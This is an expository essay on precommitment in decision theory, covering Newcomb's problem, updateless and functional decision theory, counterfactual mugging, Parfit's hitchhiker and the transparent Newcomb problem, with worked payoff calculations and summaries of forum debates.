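# Unforeseen contingencies and the limits of precommitment

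## Precommitment, policies and the need for foresight

Precommitment, which philosophers also call binding, means fixing a later action now so that the later self will not or cannot choose otherwise. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a program) should choose when unsure what its choices will bring. Agents often do better by binding themselves, but they can bind themselves only to what they have thought of, and they cannot list in advance every contingency (a situation that might arise and call for a choice). Some decision theories are claimed to get around this limit.

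Someone who wants to get up at six might leave the alarm clock in the hallway before going to bed. At six, they will prefer ten more minutes of sleep and would silence any clock within reach. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the online forum where much of this work first appeared, uses the snoozed alarm to illustrate dynamic inconsistency, which means preferring one choice beforehand and another when the moment comes. The sleeper is inconsistent because their tastes shift as the reward gets closer. Decision theorists have found stranger cases, in which the agent wants the same thing throughout but would still choose differently beforehand than in the moment.

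Meacham (2010) points out in *Binding and Its Consequences* that people mean two things by binding. One is willpower, where the agent makes a plan and invariably carries it out. The other is an extra option, an act that leads straight to the outcome the plan would have produced. The clock in the hallway is roughly an option of this sort, and the puzzles about binding mostly concern options. Such an option has to be open at some particular time to an agent who sees a reason to take it, and seeing that reason requires foresight.

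### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which binding would help is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick brought into print in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, which may be an agent or a device, forecasts this choice and puts the million in the closed box only if it forecasts one-boxing. It does this before the agent chooses, and the contents don't change afterward.

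Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Let p be the agent's probability that the closed box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. The agent's own choice counts as evidence about the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, assume a predictor that is right 99% of the time. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential agent takes only the closed box.

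The predictor can be much less accurate than that. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) calculates that EDT favours taking one box if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal would take both boxes if the predictor used statistics about groups of people, but only one if it simulated the chooser's thoughts, because the chooser might then be the simulation. Neal notes that there is still no consensus after fifty-seven years of debate.

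That dispute is about what to do once the boxes are filled. If the agent hears of the setup before the forecast and can commit itself to one-boxing, it should, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls uncontroversial in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. Even a causal agent will agree, because a commitment made at that point causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. With the 99% predictor, the commitment raises the expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000.

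The value of a precommitment depends on what it can affect. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A causal agent would gladly bind itself to one-boxing before the forecast, because that would influence the forecast. But it would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because abstaining would do nothing about the lesion.

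Binding oneself can also help when no predictor is involved. Meacham discusses a case in which Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many shrinking pieces. The whole apple is worth one unit of utility to her, but she loses ten units if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Each piece is worth accepting by itself, so she accepts them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused them all. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and avoid the loss.

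### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Two rules for choosing underlie these cases. Here x stands for what the agent has observed, a for an act, o for an outcome, U(o) for how much the agent values that outcome, and P for the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before the observations in question. A policy π assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and π(x) is the act it assigns to x. The sums run over outcomes.

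> Updateful rule: on observing x, choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | x, a) · U(o).

> Updateless rule: find the policy π that maximises Σ P(o | π) · U(o); on observing x, do π(x).

In words, an updateful agent takes in what it has seen and picks the act that now looks best. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best from the prior, and then does what that policy says for the observation it actually made. (The bars in the formulas follow EDT. A causal agent would use the probability of o if it were to bring about a, or π, by intervention.)

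*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game in which the updateful and updateless rules lead to different choices. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs reward an honest estimate, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons. Suppose Alice draws Low. Under the updateful rule she shows the card, so Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she shows every Low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so whenever she hides a High card he says 1 and she loses a dollar. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws. The updateless Alice therefore hides her Low card, and loses 25 cents that she could have saved by showing it. Demski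 and Garrabrant treat the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, in which a stranger asks for money over a coin toss the agent has already lost.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that agents who select policies, like the updateless Alice, outperform agents who update on their observations wherever the two rules disagree. An agent that selects policies can always select the one that updating would produce, but an agent that updates cannot imitate every policy. This is right if performance is measured by expected payoff under the prior. Someone who measures it from the moment Alice sees her Low card will say that she threw away a quarter. Much of the dispute over updateless theories is about which measure to use.

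The updateless rule ranks whole policies, and an example from LessWrong shows why. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. An agent that judges each answer separately may say $10, because it expects that it would have said $10 on the other side too. An agent that ranks policies says $20, because saying $20 on both sides pays $20, saying $10 on both pays $10, and the two mixed policies pay nothing.

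CDT and EDT, in their standard forms, are updateful. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that is best by its prior. Dai's first version, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), ranked single outputs, and Dai moved to whole policies the following year. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), McAllister writes out the revised procedure step by step. The algorithm computes the best mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, then looks up the output for whatever input it receives.

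In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted, including in an accurate forecast of the agent. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because it reasons that if it two-boxed, the opaque box would almost certainly be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares write their formulas for single acts, but say in a note that they prefer a version that ranks policies.

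Ranking policies does not by itself settle Newcomb's problem, because the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses, so a policy amounts to a single act. The choice depends on whether the agent treats the forecast as varying with its policy. UDT and FDT agents do. An agent that ranked policies after the forecast, purely by their causal effects, would still take both boxes.

### The argument from missing commitments

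Precommitment "requires foresight and planning", Yudkowsky and Soares object, and it can use up resources, whereas an FDT agent simply acts as it would ideally have precommitted to act. Their objection suggests a general argument against relying on particular commitments, that is, commitments to a named action in a described situation:

1. In some situations, an agent that has bound itself in advance does better than one that has not, judged ex ante (from before the agent learns the relevant facts).
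2. An agent can make a particular commitment only if it foresees the situation, and does so in time and at a bearable cost.
3. No agent foresees every situation.
4. A policy-selecting agent acts as it would have bound itself to act, whether or not it ever did.
5. So an agent that relies on particular commitments loses in some situations where a policy-selecting agent does not.

Newcomb's problem and Eve's apple support premise 1. For premise 2, *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that before the agent learns the crucial information, it must fully understand the choice it will face and have a chance to precommit. Premise 3 is hard to deny for any real agent because, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, an agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world and cannot hold in its head every way the world might be.

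The sources disagree about premise 4. Meacham constructs a rule that ranks complete strategies by the agent's initial probabilities and values, then prescribes whatever act the best strategy contains. Meacham writes that this rule does not require agents to have "willpower, plans or foresight". The LessWrong entry likewise describes a UDT agent as behaving as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to consider everything beforehand. But Demski and Garrabrant, who are sympathetic to UDT, write that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

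These claims are compatible, I think one must say, only if "foresight" covers two different demands.

An agent following Meacham's rule need not have considered the situation in advance. It can work out on the spot what its initial probabilities would have favoured, but only if those probabilities already cover the situation. Policy selection therefore removes the need to deliberate or bind oneself earlier, but it does not obviously remove the need for a prior that includes the situation.

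The inference also leaves open the possibility that an agent might make a general commitment to a rule meant to cover situations it has not listed. Schwarz discusses a proposal by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that people should bind themselves now to one-box in any Newcomb problem, even if they never expect to meet one. This would give them a standing disposition to one-box. Schwarz notes that generalising this idea, and letting the agent choose deliberately where Spohn's would act blindly, leads to theories such as FDT and Meacham's rule.

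Defenders of the standard theories can grant that the unbound agent loses and deny that this counts against them. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that in some situations, rational agents who cannot bind themselves are exploited, and that this inability is not a failure of rationality. Meacham replies that an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, and that doing well in that problem does not excuse doing badly in this one, especially when other rules avoid the loss without binding. This reply weakens the excuse, but it does not show that the unbound agent chose irrationally. A convinced two-boxer can accept the smaller payoff and still defend the choice.

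### Four ways a commitment can be missing

Premise 2 conflates several different failures. The agent may never have considered the situation, though it could have, like a shopkeeper who guards against thieves but never thinks of blackmail until a blackmailer writes. Or the agent may have considered the situation and found binding too expensive, like a shopkeeper who thought of blackmail but would not pay a lawyer to guard against so rare a threat. The agent may also commit too late, like a contestant who swears to take one box when the predictor filled the boxes an hour earlier. In a variant that Meacham describes, the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. Finally, the agent may lack the concepts to describe the situation, just as a merchant in 1700 could not have resolved never to pay a ransom for encrypted computer files.

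More thought would have helped the careless shopkeeper, and a cheaper way of binding would have helped the thrifty one. Neither would help the contestant, because the forecast already exists. The merchant's case is the hardest for a policy-selecting agent too, since a prior cannot give weight to a possibility that nobody has conceived of. The eight cases below test for these failures separately, because a theory that can handle an overlooked situation may not help with an inconceivable one.

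## Counterfactual mugging without warning

An agent may fail to consider a situation it could have imagined, and learn of it only when it is too late to commit. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes such a case. Omega, a stock character in this literature, predicts people's choices accurately and never lies. It appears without warning and tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails.

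Paying brings the agent nothing. Nesov rules out the usual hidden benefits by stipulating that the deal is unique, that Omega will never come back, and that nothing else in the world depends on the answer. Readers who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality, might hope that paying enriches a counterpart in a branch where the coin landed heads. Nesov tells them to assume that the coin lands tails in almost every branch.

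These conditions affect people's answers. A commenter on Nesov's post gives an everyday version. A lottery seller comes to the door with the last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. The householder is out, so a neighbour, Bob, buys one on their behalf for $100, and it loses. Some readers thought the householder owed Bob $100. But Bob is a friend who might do another favour one day, and nothing in the story makes the prize conditional on the householder's willingness to repay a loss. Repetition has a similar effect. LessWrong's entry on the problem reports Yudkowsky's view that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of the world and often asked such questions. If the deal recurs, unlike Nesov's one-off deal, even a causal agent can have a reason to pay, because paying now may bring $10,000 later.

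Whether paying looks good depends on when the agent does the sum. Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

> Pay when asked: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

> Refuse when asked: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

An updateless agent pays, but CDT and EDT, which disagree about Newcomb's problem, both advise refusing here. Paying cannot cause Omega to award a prize, and it is not evidence of one either, because the agent already knows there won't be one.

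With some warning, a causal agent would pay too. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. On tails, it would then lose $100 by paying and $1,000 by refusing. But Nesov's agent learns of the game and the result of the toss at the same time, when it is too late to commit. It had not considered the situation before, although it already had the concepts it needed, such as coins, bets and forecasts.

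### Deciding on the spot

Wei Dai used the mugging as the first worked example of UDT and wrote the whole game as a short computer program. An agent that has never thought about the problem before would follow the procedure below.

1. The agent builds a model of the whole game from what Omega has told it, including what would have happened on heads.
2. It gives each side of the coin the probability it would have given before the toss, which is one half. What it has observed tells it which choice it now faces, but it doesn't reduce the probability of heads to zero.
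3. It lists the available policies. Only one observation calls for a choice, so there are two: pay when asked, or refuse when asked.
4. It works out the result of each policy on each side of the coin. For heads, this means judging how Omega's prediction varies with the policy.
5. It weighs the results by the probabilities from step 2, and gets $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing.
6. It does what the better policy prescribes for the observation it has made, and hands over the $100.

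The program in *Towards a New Decision Theory* starts the agent with $100. An agent that pays ends with nothing if the coin lands one way and $10,100 if it lands the other, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses keeps its $100 either way, so the difference is again $4,950. Dai allows an imperfect predictor, provided its forecast is sufficiently more likely to be favourable if the agent pays. With Nesov's amounts, any increase above one percentage point is enough, because a one-point increase in the chance of the prize is worth ½ × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50, which equals the expected cost of paying.

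All six steps take place after Omega has arrived. A comment under Dai's post describes much the same procedure from the point of view of the agent's designer. Suppose that the designer had had the time to write a vast table listing the best output for every possible input. The agent works out what the table would have contained for the input it has just received, and returns that. Nobody ever has to write the table. (Another reader suggested the name "pass the buck" decision theory.)

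One commenter worried about paying anyone with a similar story. Nesov replies that the commitment is to pay in exactly the situation described, and that an agent that wants to generalise such commitments can work out each decision when it comes up, in a reflectively consistent way. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it never wants to exchange it for another.

### What the prior has to contain

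An updateless agent can decide to pay without having vowed to do so earlier, but its decision depends on its prior probabilities. Let ε be its prior probability of ever being in Nesov's game. A policy of paying then raises the agent's expected winnings by ε × $4,950. This is positive however small ε is, so the agent need not have thought the game likely, or thought about it at all. But if ε is zero, paying and refusing have the same expected value, and the calculation gives no reason to pay.

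In Nesov's case this demand is easy to meet. An agent that has never heard of Omega already has opinions about fair coins and honest, accurate forecasters, so it can work out what it would have said about the game if someone had described it the day before.

The prior must also have left heads a real chance. If the agent had been certain all along that the coin would land tails, the best policy by its prior would be to refuse. With a probability h of heads, paying is the better policy when h × $10,000 exceeds (1 − h) × $100, which is to say when h is above about 1%. One contributor to the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a short post by Abram Demski, called an Omega whose prize was never likely a "cheapskate" and not worth dealing with. (Coins made of mathematical facts, such as a digit of pi, make it much harder to say which prior to use.)

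Other predictors can also affect which policy is best, even if they never appear. A commenter on Nesov's post invents No-mega, who is as honest as Omega and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and otherwise plays Nesov's game. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

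One answer is that the agent can ignore No-mega because Omega has appeared and No-mega hasn't. An updateless agent can't use that answer as it stands, because if it could discard No-mega based on what it has seen, it could discard heads for the same reason. Another commenter argues more convincingly that the prior itself should favour Omega. Meeting Omega is more probable than meeting Omega while a hidden No-mega waits to reward refusal, and a hidden predictor who rewards paying is about as likely as one who rewards refusing. That seems right for most priors. But it means the figure of $4,950 justifies paying only if the unseen predictors roughly cancel out, and an agent whose prior heavily favoured No-megas would be correct, by its own standards, to refuse.

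### The objection that the agent never committed

According to LessWrong's entry, people generally agree that an agent that can commit in advance to paying should do so, and they disagree only about whether an agent that didn't commit should pay. Chris Leong discussed the disputed case on the forum in December 2019, leaning towards paying but finding the usual reasons for it weak.

Leong's refuser accepts that they would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but claims this is irrelevant because it didn't. Repeating that they would have missed the prize therefore doesn't answer them. The refuser also accepts that they would have committed to paying if given the chance. But they had no such chance, and Leong thinks the burden is on those who favor paying to explain why the refuser should act as though they had committed.

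Newcomb's problem doesn't provide the explanation. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that one-boxes as though it had committed to doing so learns that it was in effect committed all along, and it gets the million. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails would prefer not to have been committed to paying, and if it refuses, it learns that it wasn't committed.

Demski's post had already named these two kinds of case. In all-upside cases, the agent does better in its actual situation by choosing as it would have chosen long before. In mixed-upside cases, the gains go to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes exist when it chooses. Demski calls the claim of higher expected value in these cases "quite subjective", because it depends entirely on the prior. LessWrong classes Newcomb's problem as all-upside and the mugging as mixed-upside.

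The distinction matters for the argument from missing commitments, according to which agents without a policy-selecting theory sometimes lose. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem end up with less money than one-boxers, but an agent who refuses the mugger ends up with $100 more than one who pays. The refuser has lost only if we also count what would have happened had the coin landed the other way.

One reply appeals to the sort of person one would like to be. A commenter on Nesov's post asks the reader to imagine Omega announcing, a moment from now, that the coin landed heads and that it would have paid the reader $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that the reader would refuse to pay on tails. The reader would then wish to be someone who pays. The commenter argues that, since the heads and tails announcements are equally likely, the reader should want to be that sort of person now, and such a person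 hands over the money when asked. Another commenter objects that the announcements aren't equally likely, because Omega has already announced tails. The objection is fair, because the reply depends on giving heads a probability of one half after the agent has learned that the coin landed tails, and whether to do that is what's in dispute.

Another reply is that if Omega predicts people by simulating them, an agent asked to pay can't be sure that it is the real one. It might be the simulation that Omega runs after the coin lands heads, in which case its decision to pay would earn the real agent $10,000. An agent that cared about its original would find paying worthwhile if it thought this only about 1% likely. Leong considered this reasoning imprecise. The reply also changes the problem, because the agent no longer knows that the coin landed tails. An agent that pays because of this doubt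 is an ordinary updateful agent with an unusual belief. The reply gives no reason to pay if Omega predicts without simulating.

The longest exchange was about whether decision theory is itself a form of thinking ahead. A respondent who favoured paying argued that asking in the abstract how to make decisions is partly asking how one would like to make them in future. On this view, it counts against a decision procedure if someone following it would commit to an act and then prefer a different one when the time came.

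A causal agent looking ahead to the mugging wants its later self to pay if Omega asks. When Omega does ask, the agent wants to refuse, even though it had allowed for everything that has happened. Ordinary changes of plan don't have this fault. Someone who sets out for the grocery store and turns back on hearing that it is closed never intended to visit a closed store.

The respondent also argued that a theory must not be judged by its own standard. Suppose an evidential agent asks which rule would do best in future situations, as judged from within each situation. It will choose EDT, because EDT already evaluates acts that way. Any other theory could be defended in the same way. If the agent instead asks which rule has the highest expected value as judged now, it will choose something like UDT.

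Leong accepted all of this for future muggings. An agent that foresees one should commit either to paying or to being updateless in general. But a mugging could also be happening now, to someone who has had no time to think about muggings. Leong wanted a reason that would apply to that person, and said that defining decision theory as advice for later was an attempt to prove the point by definition.

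Leong also thought that the appeal to averages was circular. Its conclusion is that the agent should take the heads case into account, and its evidence is that payers do better on average, but that average already includes the heads case. The respondent thought that the refuser was the one arguing in a circle, because the agent's knowledge that it is not in the heads case matters only if one has already decided to judge the choice after updating on that knowledge. The respondent added that without the possibility of heads, this would be a different problem, in which Omega asks for $100 out of the blue. Leong answered that the story needs heads only as something that might have happened, and that the dispute is about whether such possibilities matter.

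Both charges of circularity are sound. The average payoff is a reason to pay only if the heads outcome still matters after the coin lands tails, and saving $100 is a reason to refuse only if it doesn't. Leong and others have cited Yudkowsky's slogan that rational agents should win in favour of refusing, but the slogan can't settle the question without a prior decision about whether the winner is the agent with more money after tails or the agent with better prospects before the toss.

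The argument about thinking ahead is stronger because it gives a reason for judging from the earlier standpoint, which is that anyone studying the problem in advance is actually in that position. But for the same reason, it applies only to people who have been warned. Someone who reads about counterfactual mugging today and resolves to pay is making a general commitment with the kind of foresight that Nesov's agent lacked.

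The respondent tried to extend the argument to that agent. Agents face more than one decision, and evolution or a designer has shaped them beforehand, with no sharp line between that shaping and thinking ahead. This may explain why a well-made agent would pay, but it gives an agent that was made differently no new reason to pay.

In the end the respondent conceded that how an agent responds to a single mugging is largely up to the agent, and insisted only that it should not refuse forever. Leong took this as an admission that refusing a one-off request can be reasonable, and it is hard to read it otherwise. The respondent also warned that much of the argument fails for agents with limited reasoning ability, but still thought it right to pay.

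Leong also considered a version with higher stakes, in which Omega asks for the agent's hand on tails and would have saved the agent's life on heads. The respondent compared this to a pact between two people, each prepared to suffer serious harm to save the other because they trust the other to do the same. Giving up a hand can be worthwhile if one's own life might just as easily have been at stake. Leong replied that this would not persuade an agent that is selfish about counterfactuals, meaning one that doesn't care what happens to the selves it might have been.

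### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong eventually found a different argument persuasive. It uses a symmetric version of the mugging called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Leong and the LessWrong user Cousin_it had thought of independently. Omega tosses a coin, announces the result and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid if the coin had landed the other way.

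| Policy | Net result on heads | Net result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent treats what it would have done on tails as fixed. If it would have paid on tails, it gets $10,000 by refusing and $9,900 by paying. If it would have refused on tails, it gets nothing by refusing and loses $100 by paying. Refusing is better by $100 either way. The same reasoning applies on tails, so this agent refuses however the coin lands and gets nothing. An agent that ranks policies pays in both cases and gets $9,900.

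In the original mugging, a refuser can point out that they really are $100 better off, but here they can't. Even someone who cares only about the side of the coin that came up should wish they decided the way the payer does. Leong concluded that one should evaluate policies, and that it is a mistake to consider only possibilities that fit what one already knows.

A critic replied that an updateful agent can pay in this game without caring about a counterfactual self. The agent knows that it reasons much the same on heads as on tails. If it pays on heads, it very probably would have paid on tails, so Omega has very probably predicted that and will hand over $10,000 in the real world. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma against one's twin. An agent could therefore pay in this game and refuse in the original mugging, where paying gains it nothing in the real world. Leong accepted that paying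 in one doesn't commit an agent to paying in the other.

Leong at first disputed the rest of the reply, arguing that the two selves see different things and so could act differently. Leong later conceded the point and suggested that Omega should ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that agreeing to pay the smaller sum would not automatically mean agreeing to pay the larger. The two decisions would still be related, though less closely, because an agent willing to give up $100 for a $10,000 prize would probably give up $200 as well.

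So LessWrong's statement that an updateful agent gets nothing is too broad. It holds for an agent, such as a causal one, that treats its behaviour on the other side as independent of its present choice. An evidential agent that recognises the correlation between the two can collect the $9,900 without being updateless.

The symmetric game still weakens the refuser's position, because "the other side didn't happen" is a bad reason for ignoring what one would have done there. But the case for paying in Nesov's problem needs a further step. In the symmetric game, paying on both sides beats refusing on both sides however the coin lands, so no possible self has to lose for another to gain. In Nesov's game, the self who sees tails loses $100 so that the self who sees heads can gain $10,000. Leong thought that, given a reasonable attitude to risk, the symmetry of the coin made paying the natural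 choice once one is ranking policies. But someone can reject that trade and still accept everything the symmetric game shows.

Cousin_it gave another argument, which turns the average gain in Nesov's game into a certain one. Suppose the agent can bet on the coin at even odds before the toss. An agent that will pay Omega can stake $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands tails, it wins $5,050, pays Omega $100 and keeps $4,950. If it lands heads, the agent receives $10,000 from Omega, loses $5,050 and again keeps $4,950. Whatever bet a refuser makes, a payer can bet so as to end up $4,950 ahead of them however the coin lands. Leong pointed out that an agent with time to place a bet also has time to commit itself, so it is no longer in Nesov's situation.

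### A mugging with no mugger

Some people distrust the mugging because it seems contrived to trick them. According to LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant prefers the High/Low card game for this reason. In that game, Alice loses p² dollars, where p is Bob's estimate of the chance that her card is High, and nobody offers a reward for what a player would have done.

Bob loses p² if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High. If he thinks the chance of High is q, his expected loss is (1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)², which is smallest when p = q. He therefore does best by stating what he believes.

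Alice loses 25 cents each time if she hides every card. If she shows only her Low cards, only her High cards, or every card, Bob can always tell which card she has, and she loses 50 cents on average.

Showing only some of her Low cards doesn't help Alice much. If she showed half of them at random, Bob would put the chance that a hidden card is High at two thirds, and she would lose about 33 cents on average. Because Bob is accurate, his estimates average one half whatever Alice does. The average of p² is the square of his average estimate plus the variance of his estimates, so her expected loss is 25 cents plus the variance. Any information she gives him makes his estimates vary more, which increases her expected loss.

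Alice's position resembles the mugging when she sees a Low card. By hiding it, she gives up a certain saving of 25 cents. If the card had been High, the same policy would have cost her 25 cents instead of a dollar, a saving of 75 cents. Before the deal, the policy's expected gain is ½ × $0.75 − ½ × $0.25 = 25 cents. The self who benefits again doesn't exist, so Leong's objection applies to Alice as much as to Omega's victim. The game makes it harder to dismiss the whole problem as a trick, though it doesn't answer the objection. People keep secrets in the same way when they decline to comment on a rumour even though they have nothing to hide, so that their silence will give nothing away when they do have something to hide.

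Alice faces a dilemma only because Bob can work out her habits. If he always said one half when he saw no card, regardless of her habits, she could show every Low card, hide every High one, and lose only 12.5 cents on average. Bob only has to draw the right conclusion when she doesn't show her card, which requires no superhuman ability or special offer.

Alice usually knows the rules before she draws, so she has the warning that Nesov's agent lacked. Demski and Garrabrant observe that before the game she would want to visibly commit to hiding her card. The cases would match only if she learned the rules with the Low card already in her hand. An updateless Alice could still use the even odds from before the draw to compare the policies, and keep the card hidden. But the policy would have been worth 25 cents to her only if Bob could predict how she would play a game she had never heard of.

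## The transparent Newcomb problem and the cost of committing case by case

Nesov's agent had no warning of Omega's offer. Other agents foresee a problem but still don't commit, because committing costs something and the problem may never arise. The usual example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher (2006). The small box holds $1,000, and the agent can see whether the large box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor put the million there only if it forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

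Suppose the agent sees two full boxes. Taking both pays $1,001,000 and taking the large box alone pays $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT agree on taking both. In the ordinary problem, an evidential agent takes one box because its choice is evidence about what the closed box holds, but here it can already see the contents. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were reasoning evidentially. Many of them agreed, after some discussion, that their argument worked just as well with transparent boxes.

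The forecast concerns what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which keeps the problem coherent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains that if the predictor forecast the agent's actual choice instead, the agent could make it wrong every time. The agent would only have to take one box when the million was missing and both when it was there. Meacham, discussing an older version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, avoids this problem by excluding agents disposed to choose this way, a rule that Drescher's version doesn't need.

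### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar choice without boxes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once in the city, a causal agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An evidential agent wouldn't pay either, since it is already safe and learning that it had paid would only be bad news. Both can predict this while in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

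Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent, and the payoffs support this claim, provided that an agent who finds the large box empty takes the $1,000.

| What happens | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the benefit and gives up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| The agent gets the benefit and keeps the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| The agent doesn't get the benefit | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

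Every figure in the last column is $1,001,000 lower than the one to its left, and subtracting the same amount from every outcome can't change which choice is best.

Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains this. The reader pictures a pile of money left on the table in one story and a death in the desert in the other. The hitchhiker who refuses to pay also betrays someone who saved their life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That is a fair response to the difference in vividness, but the betrayal may be more than framing. A comment under Schwarz's post points out that real people also care about integrity, reputation and doing the right thing. A hitchhiker who cares about these loses something by breaking the promise, so the payoffs in the table no longer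 apply.

### What each policy is worth

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these values before the forecast:

| On seeing a full large box | On seeing an empty one | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
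| Take both | Take one | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to take only the large box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. Leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box earns nothing, because the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a full one. For an agent that takes the $1,000 when the large box is empty, one-boxing on a full box is worth $979,010 more than two-boxing. One-boxing would stay ahead even with a much less accurate predictor, as long as the accuracy exceeded about 50.03%.

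An FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million. It considers what would follow if its decision procedure responded to a full box with "take both". The predictor would very probably have foreseen that response and left the box empty. The agent knows the box is full, but it doesn't use that knowledge to rule out the case in which the box would have been empty.

One-boxing here is easier to accept than paying Omega after tails, because the one-boxer gives up $1,000 but still leaves with $1,000,000, while the person who pays Omega gets nothing in return. But the sacrifice is just as real at the moment of choice. About one in a hundred committed two-boxers will find the box full because the predictor made a mistake, and they will leave with $1,001,000.

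### Three arguments for leaving the thousand

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal and evidential agents would both precommit to one-boxing if they knew about the problem in advance. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to predictably behave as though one had.

Schwarz's account of binding gives a reason to doubt that step. On this account, an agent who binds itself turns its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. Schwarz says a rational agent might end up one-boxing in this way but could not rationally *decide* to one-box. Binding is worthwhile because it happens while the agent can still influence the forecast, which is no longer possible once the agent faces a full box. So someone can consistently approve of binding and disapprove of one-boxing without being bound, and the argument from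 precommitment needs further support.

The argument from the value of information starts from the standard economic view that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. An evidential agent does expect seeing the boxes to make it worse off. If it put on a blindfold before the forecast, and the predictor forecast its choice with the blindfold on, it would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, where it takes one box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold it expects $11,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

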